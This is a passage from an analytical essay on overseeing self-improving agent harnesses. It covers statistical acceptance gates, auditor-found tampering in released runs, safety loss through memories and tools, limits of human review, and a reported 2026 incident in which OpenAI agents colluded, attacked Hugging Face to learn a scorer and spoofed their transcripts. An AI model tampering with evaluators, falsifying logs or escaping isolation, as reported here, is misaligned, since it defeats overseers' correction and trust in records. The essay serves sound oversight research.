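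*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that avoids the need for fresh tasks by restricting feedback. REUSE tests every candidate on the same evaluation tasks but reveals to the proposer only which candidate it promoted, if any. The proposer can still read traces from a separate set of development tasks.

Because decisions are the only thing that leaks, the method can count everything the proposer might have learned. If each round has K candidates, then before round t, with p promotions so far, there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the promotion rounds. REUSE divides its error budget α among all of them, so each comparison gets

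δₜ,ₚ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

The smallest gain the test can reliably detect is about √(2d · ln(2/δₜ,ₚ) / n), where d is the share of tasks on which the old and new versions get different results. The table uses this formula with one candidate per round, α = 5% and d = 20%.

| Evaluation tasks | Smallest detectable gain in round 1 | In round 100, after five promotions |
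|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 37 points |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.7 points |

If two versions differ on 20% of tasks, their scores can differ by at most 20 points, so with 100 tasks this gate would have effectively stopped accepting new versions long before round 100. Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on 200-round runs that edited ordinary classification programs, with evaluation sets of thousands of examples. It made no false promotions, while up to 20.7% of promotions under other methods were false, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best. But scoring a classifier on thousands of examples takes little compute, while each agent task may take many model calls.

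A reviewer who can tolerate a few bad edits can use a looser standard. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted edits that make the agent worse by ε or more, instead of the chance of accepting even one. Each accepted edit allows a less strict test later, so the run can keep accepting edits for longer. They tested this method, TRUST, on harness edits with three benchmarks and two models. When the run accepted any edit that raised the validation score, an average of 45.59% of accepted edits were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. TRUST also produced the highest final gains of the methods compared, averaging 24.84 points.

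TRUST's guarantee has two weaknesses. TRUST reuses validation tasks while the proposer gets feedback from them, and it corrects for the resulting bias with a number the user must choose in advance. If the real bias is larger, the guarantee fails. Losses within the tolerance ε can also add up over a run. If ε is one point, TRUST could accept 20 edits that each make the agent slightly less than a point worse, leaving it almost 20 points worse overall. Wu and colleagues note that regulators of medical prediction models face the same gradual decline, which statisticians call bio-creep.

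A strict gate may accept no edits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on the shared budget of Wu and colleagues, acknowledges that its gate may abstain indefinitely. Accepting few or no edits can be the right outcome. *PACE* (2026) plots accuracy on held-out tasks during runs with a small Qwen model. A run that accepted every apparent gain adopted about 15 edits and drifted below its starting accuracy, while a run with a statistical gate adopted almost none and stayed level. The plot leaves out the score that the run was optimising, so it doesn't show how the gap between the two scores develops. A reviewer can plot both scores after a run by testing every tenth stored version on held-out tasks, as long as the same held-out results aren't used both to choose a version and to prove its quality.

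An error budget works only if the run counts every test. Wu and colleagues require the system to reserve a test's share of the budget before it gets any results, to record failed and interrupted tests, and to keep the count when it restarts. They also put the evaluator and the budget records where the edited harness can't change them. Separate runs on the same tasks also need to share a count. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A team that starts ten runs on the same tasks and submits only the best for review is in much the same position as a contestant with ten accounts, so the reviewer needs the logs of the other nine runs.

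## What happens to harmful edits when nobody reviews the iterations that follow?

A harmful edit that nobody removes can pass to every later version built on it. Wang and colleagues, who tested model auditors on planted tampering, provide the most direct evidence of how often this happens. They ran one of those auditors, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the released records of five systems and found suspected tampering in all of them. In the two systems with the longest runs, the final best agents still contained several of the suspect edits, some from the first ten iterations.

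An agent can also become less safe without any tampering. In several experiments, agents carried out harmful requests more often after collecting memories, tools or workflows from ordinary work.

### Suspected tampering in released runs

Three of the five systems are the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow. The fourth, ADAS, searches for new agent designs and keeps an archive of earlier ones. The fifth, ScientistOne, automates research. Wang and colleagues included it as a borderline case because it doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents change the files and settings of their workspace. The researchers used only the main runs from each system's original paper and gave Luna one iteration at a time.

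| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, the researchers took the version that each system's own rule ranked best, followed its parent links back to the start, and counted the findings along the way that were still active. The figures are averages over several runs. ADAS has no figure because its released material isn't enough to rebuild the lineage.

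In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. This is partly because an early edit reaches all of its version's descendants, while a version edited at iteration 90 has few or none. A reviewer who skips the early iterations because their scores were low would therefore miss the edits that had the most time to spread.

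The counts are not evidence that selection favours tampering. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, at 1.18 findings per iteration, a lineage of three average edits would carry 3.5 findings. In HyperAgents, five or six average edits would account for the 5.2 findings. If the real lineages were longer, the best agents carried fewer findings than the same number of average edits would have produced.

### How far to trust the audit

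Nearly everything in the table depends on Luna's judgement, and the researchers checked only a sample of its 774 findings by hand. Luna's false-alarm rate in the planted test was 6.3%. If errors were independent, an iteration with ten harmless edits that resembled tampering would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding at that rate. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms, but a system that makes large changes gives Luna more chances to be wrong. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the true rates higher than those in the table.

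Some findings may concern edits that a system's design allowed. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings fell under evaluation, although the developers had kept the official evaluator out of the system's reach. This is probably because the categories describe what code does, regardless of where it sits. If the agent's own check of its work is distorted, that counts as an evaluation fault even though the official score remains correct. Such a fault can still misdirect later edits, but it is less serious than a false official score.

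The effect of run length is also hard to separate from the effect of design. AFlow's runs were short, at no more than 20 iterations, and several of its final agents had no findings. But AFlow also had less than a sixth as many findings per iteration as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a longer run might also have ended with few findings. Within HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the number of findings in the best agent's lineage grew as the runs went on, which is better evidence that length matters than the comparison between systems.

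The percentages are therefore best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look. The persistence of harmful edits is easier to believe than the exact rates, because neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor HyperAgents requires a person to remove them.

### Less caution without any tampering

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They studied changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The last three can all occur in a harness around a fixed model. In two of their experiments, they measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after improvement on ordinary programming tasks.

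| What the agent had gained | Requests refused, before and after | Harmful code produced, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies from three rounds of software repair | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow: 20 iterations of optimisation by AFlow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The memory experiment used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but its rate of harmful output rose by only 20, so the agent often stopped refusing and then failed to carry out the request.

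AFlow produced a harmless-looking workflow that asked the model for three independent answers and then combined them. The combining step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which could also be the more dangerous one when the request was harmful. This breaks none of the seven obligations that Wang and colleagues use to define tampering. Their audit flagged nothing in AFlow's final agents for HumanEval, the set of programming problems that Shao and colleagues also used. The two groups studied separate runs, but their results show why a reviewer should repeat the safety tests even when an audit for tampering finds nothing.

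Safety can also drop suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent that stored its experiences, and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A reviewer who had checked the agent at round 50 would have seen no sign of trouble, though this is one simulation with very few queries.

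To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could create a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, which was more sensitive. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. (The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but the results table shows 76% only for the worst model, GPT-4o.) The tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. A person who approved each tool when the agent created it could have caught only the flawed tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls for a safety check at each update and another when the agent reuses what it stored.

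When Shao and colleagues warned the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Do later experiments agree?

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in different systems. They let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. Every model carried out more harmful requests than before on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

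The researchers also tested the agents every 20 steps while their memories grew, using simulated household tasks. The rates rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. To test whether longer prompts caused the increase, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, compared with 51% with the memories.

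Zhao and colleagues think that memories of successful work encourage an agent to act because they describe how to finish a task and seldom when to refuse one. This is probably only part of the explanation, because in up to 39% of the household cases they examined for a given model, the memory had mainly corrected an output format that had stopped the agent from completing the task. Those agents had become more competent rather than less cautious. Storing examples of refusals limited the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

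*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to harness optimisation, because its agents could edit their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's records. After they modified themselves, they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while paired agents that had not changed failed none.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the procedure searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the modified agent would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, including those the search rejected, the modified agents failed 1,105 (about 32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (about 24%). This eight-point gap is a better measure of the difference, though the candidates also came from a search for failures.

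Edits to tools did the most damage, with failures in 56% of the selected tests. One edited tool made removing private details optional when it should have been the default. A monitor that read the model's reasoning stopped 90% of the harmful outputs that followed edits to instructions, but only 55% of those that followed edits to tools. The reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was at fault, so a reviewer needs to inspect the tool as well.

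An unsafe edit can persist for a long time without causing harm. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, each of which learned partly from malicious tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. Some of the findings in the lineages that Wang and colleagues traced may likewise never have affected a result.

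Newer models don't all behave alike on the memory test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Shao and colleagues, repeated the test with 11 models, using 40 cases in which past experience rewarded a bad shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses, with or without the memories. The other ten models all did worse with the memories. GPT-5.2, for example, gave unsafe responses in none of the ten customer-service cases without the memories and in all ten with them.

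The same report describes an experiment in which self-modification did not reduce safety. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then tested one agent's rewritten file with four models against 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. All four models resisted at least as well as before, and successful attacks on the weakest model fell from 16 to 10. Many popular posts on the network were about security, which may explain the improvement. Since all four models used the same file, this is a single case of self-modification, but it shows that an unreviewed change can make an agent safer if the experience behind it happens to encourage caution.

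### Code that a model keeps revising

A harness is partly ordinary code, and repeated revision can damage that too. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of security-critical code that they had checked with analysis tools and expert review. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, without human involvement between revisions, producing 400 versions.

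| Revisions | Average security flaws per version |
|---|---|
| First | 2.1 |
| 3 to 7 | 4.7 |
| 8 to 10 | 6.2 |

Requests for new features led to the most flaws and requests for better security led to the fewest. Only 27% of the revisions that were meant to improve security made the code more secure overall, and most of those came in the first three rounds. Later revisions introduced subtler faults that outweighed those gains.

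This experiment had no selection step, so each revision became the basis for the next, whether it was better or worse. An optimisation run that rejects poor versions might do better if its tests cover security. The code also became more complex, and flaws increased with complexity, so some of the rise may just reflect having more code to make mistakes in. GPT-4o is an old model, but *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) later found degradation with three models, including GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, in both Java and Python.

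*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* also gives a reason not to rely on automatic scanners alone. Static analysis, which looks for known kinds of flaw without running the code, found degradation rates of 4.2% to 10.5%. When a model reviewed the code for reliability, the rates were 42.5% for GPT-5-Nano and 46.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the two methods look for different faults and the reviewing model may have raised false alarms.

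Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three model-only revisions before a person reviews the code. They base this limit on the rising number of flaws, but did not test whether three works better than two or ten.

### Small losses between parent and child

Shukla and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the first three revisions and the last three in their experiment, but not between consecutive revisions. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it could have found no significant change at any step.

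An acceptance rule can have the same weakness, as TRUST does when it tolerates small losses. Suppose a rule accepts a new version whose score is at most ε points below its parent's:

S(Hₖ) ≥ S(Hₖ₋₁) − ε

After K iterations, the rule guarantees only that

S(H_K) ≥ S(H₀) − K·ε

If each check allows the refusal rate to fall one percentage point from the previous iteration, an agent that refused 90% of harmful requests at the start could refuse 80% after ten iterations while passing every check.

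Ten maximum losses in a row are unlikely for the score that the run is trying to raise. They are more plausible for something that the run doesn't select for, such as refusals. The remedy is to keep the original harness as a reference and also require

S(Hₖ) ≥ S(H₀) − ε

A reviewer needs far fewer tasks to detect the accumulated loss than to detect the loss from a single step. Detecting a ten-point loss takes roughly a hundredth as many tasks as detecting a one-point loss.

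Comparing a new version only with the original can miss a decline in anything that has improved since the start. If a score rises from 60% to 80% and then slips back to 65%, the harness still beats the original. The reviewer can catch this drop by also comparing the new version with the best one that a person has approved. It helps to rerun both reference versions alongside the new one, since a change in the model service or the test environment could make their stored scores misleading.

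### How long a harmful edit waits for a review

Suppose that a person reviews the run after every m iterations, and that a harmful edit is equally likely to occur in any of them. An edit in iteration j has m − j later iterations built on it before the review, so the average is

[(m − 1) + (m − 2) + … + 0] / m = (m − 1)/2

| Iterations between reviews | Average number of later iterations built on the edit |
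|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 49.5 |

This assumes that the reviewer finds the edit. If reviews happen every m iterations, and each one covers the whole harness again but has only a 50% chance of finding the edit, the edit survives for an average of m further iterations. When m is ten, the average rises from 4.5 to 14.5 iterations, provided the run continues long enough. If the reviewer reads only the changes since the last review, nobody looks at a missed edit again, and it may stay for the rest of the run.

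The formula also assumes that each iteration builds on the one before. In a system with an archive, many later versions descend from other branches and don't inherit the harmful edit. Even versions that inherit it can include changes that don't depend on it. The average therefore measures how much later work the edit could affect, which may be more than a person would have to repair.

A longer interval between human reviews could also make a harmful edit harder to find, because the reviewer has more changes to read and later edits may have altered the code around it. None of these studies varied that interval and measured how many harmful edits reviewers found. Researchers could test this by planting the same harmful edit in copies of a run and asking different people to review them 1, 10 and 100 iterations later.

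## How much of a long run can people read?

Frequent reviews help only if people can read what the run has written since the last one. AHE produces millions of tokens of traces per iteration. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The edits are shorter but need closer reading. Tufano's unaided developers needed 42 minutes to review each small program. At that rate, it would take 70 hours to review 100 iterations that each changed a program's worth of code.

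Software companies have the same problem with ordinary code, and one of them let researchers measure it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before the company merges it into the shared code.

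By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, though AI may not explain all of it. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect on a given developer is a factor of about 1.5.

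The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

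If these shares and the volume start from about the same date, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment from 39 to about 65. People would therefore have been doing more reviewing than before but covering a smaller share of the code.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, since a sound change needs no comment. Written reviews also got slower. Among merged pull requests that received one, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass the queue for written review.

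### What a flat revert rate can show

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within seven days of an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were therefore busier in general, and there was no clear sign that they made extra repairs.

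This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence of how well people reviewed the code. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. A flat merge rate is even weaker evidence of careful review, because more lenient review would also keep it flat.

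Revert rates would be a worse guide to the quality of edits to a harness than of edits to a product. Customers complain when a product stops working, but an edit that makes unfinished tasks count as passes raises the score, so nobody complains. An optimisation run reverts the edits that its own tests catch, so a low revert rate could mean that the edits are good or that the tests are weak.

### Is the gap as wide elsewhere?

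In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Forty-two accounts each used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these, or about 40% in the projects that were active throughout, compared with about 50% in early 2024. An optimisation run resembles these accounts more than it resembles a developer who uses AI for some of the work.

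*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports even less review of pull requests written by agents. Of 33,596 in popular projects, 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the share that nobody read is probably below 61%.

Older research suggests why reviewers struggle to absorb more code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change. A tool that writes code faster doesn't help reviewers understand it faster. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, which linked participation in reviews to software quality after release.

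### What Anthropic reports about its own code

By its own figures, Anthropic is much closer to full automation. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

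The share depends on what one counts. The 80% covers lines merged into production, while Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more that include scripts and experimental code. In January, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% and concluded that it was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was then nearer 50%.

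An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, all of which the company's engineers had missed. The estimate doesn't include false alarms. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. They note that a person can supervise and approve output without understanding it, and that no leading developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what AI writes.

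### From approving steps to watching results

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops or the user interrupts it.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
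|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. That duration then fell somewhat.

Anthropic interprets the two rows together as showing that experienced users change strategy, intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Its internal data fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which makes sense if the agent needed less correction.

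The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same data more skeptically, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise from 5% to 9% may even overstate how much more attention they pay, because turns differ in length. In a later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. That study grouped people by their knowledge of the task, not their time with the tool, but if experienced users' turns are longer to the same degree, they interrupt less often per action than new users do. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

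Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence of declining attention. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% did so when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

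Anthropic used this result to argue for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from research on automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less carefully once it usually works. He and colleagues cite earlier warnings that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people checked more when they felt accountable for the decision, which offers a partial remedy.

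Both readings are probably right about different things. The same users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They evidently paid more attention to a question about the whole task than to repeated requests to run commands. Giving up step-by-step approval may not weaken oversight much if people then look carefully at something more informative.

The score of an optimisation run, the obvious thing to check, can rise through tampering, overfitting or luck. There may also be nobody present to interrupt the run. Anthropic describes one customer, Nuro, whose agents work overnight to raise evaluation metrics and deliver finished pull requests by morning. A reviewer of such work needs results that the agents were not trying to raise, such as those from held-out tasks and safety tests, and has to read at least some of the changes.

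### Reading a random tenth

Suppose that a run contains m harmful changes and that a reviewer reads each change with a probability of 10%, chosen at random. If the reviewer always recognises a harmful change, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9ᵐ. If the reviewer recognises each one with probability q, independently of the others, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.1q)ᵐ

The table uses three values of q. One is 50%, the share of faults that Tufano's developers typically found, and another is 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers. Neither group was looking at harness edits, so these values are only illustrations.

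| Harmful changes in the run | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 13% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 24% |

Reading a random sample is therefore a fair way to discover that a run has many harmful changes, but it's poor at catching a single one. A perfect reviewer who reads a tenth of the changes finds, on average, only a tenth of the harmful ones, so most stay in the run. Finding none is also weak evidence that the run is safe. For the same reviewer, a run would need 29 harmful changes before the chance of seeing none of them fell below 5%.

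The middle column may be too optimistic, because recognition failures tend to be correlated. A reviewer who doesn't know what a log marker is for will miss every edit that removes one. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of recognising all ten harmful changes and otherwise recognises none, the chance of finding at least one falls from 40% to 33%.

For a very long run, the number of changes a reviewer reads matters more than the percentage. Bodkin and colleagues make this calculation for audits in which developers must explain their work. If 5% of the work would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The same arithmetic applies to harness changes. Forty-five changes are nearly half of a 100-iteration run but less than 1% of a 10,000-iteration run. A reviewer who recognizes only half of the bad changes they read would need to read 91 changes for the same 90% chance.

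### Reading the riskiest tenth

A reviewer can do better by reading the changes most likely to be harmful. Let t be the share of harmful changes that a risk label places in the tenth that the reviewer reads. The chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − tq)ᵐ

Random reading corresponds to t = 0.1. With q = 0.5, increasing t from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the chance of finding a single harmful change from 5% to 30%. But if the labels put most harmful changes in the low-risk group, t can fall below 0.1, and the reviewer would do better to ignore the labels and read at random. At t = 0, the reviewer never finds a harmful change, however many the run contains.

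The usefulness of labels therefore depends largely on who writes them. AHE's proposer failed to predict most of the regressions it caused, so a reviewer who used its manifests to rank the changes would have checked the wrong ones first. Code comments can also mislead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's comments about its log markers did. Labels are more trustworthy when fixed code derives them from facts the proposer can't misreport, such as whether an edit changes the code that saves scores. These labels can still miss a harmful sentence in an ordinary prompt file. A model auditor can help catch such edits, but it also misses some and raises false alarms.

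*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of developers used AI to prioritize the changes they had to review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling the volume of changes.

Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random even when auditors also look for signs of risk. A reviewer with time to read a tenth of the changes could choose 8% by risk and 2% at random. If ten harmful changes had been wrongly labeled low-risk, the random sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. Over five similar runs, the chance rises to 64%, so random sampling is more useful for testing the labels over time than for protecting any single run.

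## What have investigators been able to establish after real long runs?

The detection rates in earlier sections come mostly from planted faults and ordinary code. The four cases below are from the summer of 2026, when several teams had to work out what agents had done during long autonomous work, or whether their results were sound. None was an optimisation run in which a system edited its own harness, but the reviewers faced a problem that such runs also create. They had to judge more work than they could easily read, and some of it was recorded or explained only by the agents themselves.

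### The July attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started an evaluation with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the scorer instead. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

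METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August, and published on 26 August.

They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The agreed scope covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. It excluded how training had produced that behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems.

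OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the report, argued that nobody should call such an investigation independent. This objection is a good reason not to read the report as a full account of the incident, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings, which METR says it stands by.

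### Checking that the records were complete

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were all the relevant transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

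It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for contact with the board. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely source of six more. METR concludes that the agents in this set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts, many of which have gaps, capture a little over 90% of it. With one of the 100 messages untraced, the true share from known agents could still be as low as about 95%.

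The larger set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some transcripts were false in places. Agents had tampered with the component that executes tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. The entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have paused and printed "REAL" immediately returned "SPOOFTEST".

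An earlier automatic search for deception had missed this tampering, and the search METR then designed to find it still missed at least one known case. METR found no subtle or extensive falsification but can't rule it out, because a well-made false entry would look normal. A separate log of tool calls would help only if the agents could not access the code that writes it.

### Models as readers of the logs

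Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each. Even at one million tokens apiece, reading all 1,300 at the speed assumed in the previous section would take 65,000 hours. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, only part of which the investigators could check.

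Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents were also too charitable. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the first analysis agent did not plainly call this deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

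The investigators' counts depended on how they worded their questions. Using strict criteria, they found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria gave about 50%.

Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Several LessWrong readers objected to this choice of model, and one asked whether the investigators could have used another company's. Having an unrelated model analyze even a random tenth of the transcripts would have shown how much the two disagreed, although agreement wouldn't prove either right.

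METR calls its answers preliminary and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also says an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI assistance.

### A week before OpenAI noticed

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on 13 July.

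The delay also weakened the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator rights on the cluster that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages before then. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and because they had little reason to tamper with them. But METR could not check, because it had no transcripts from those last days.

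AHE completed an iteration about every three hours. At that rate, a run could complete about 50 more iterations if a problem went unnoticed for a week, and a system with enough access could also alter the records of earlier ones. Copying the records to separate storage after every iteration would limit the risk of tampering, even if nobody read them until later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws the related lesson that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

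### Why single actions were too small a unit

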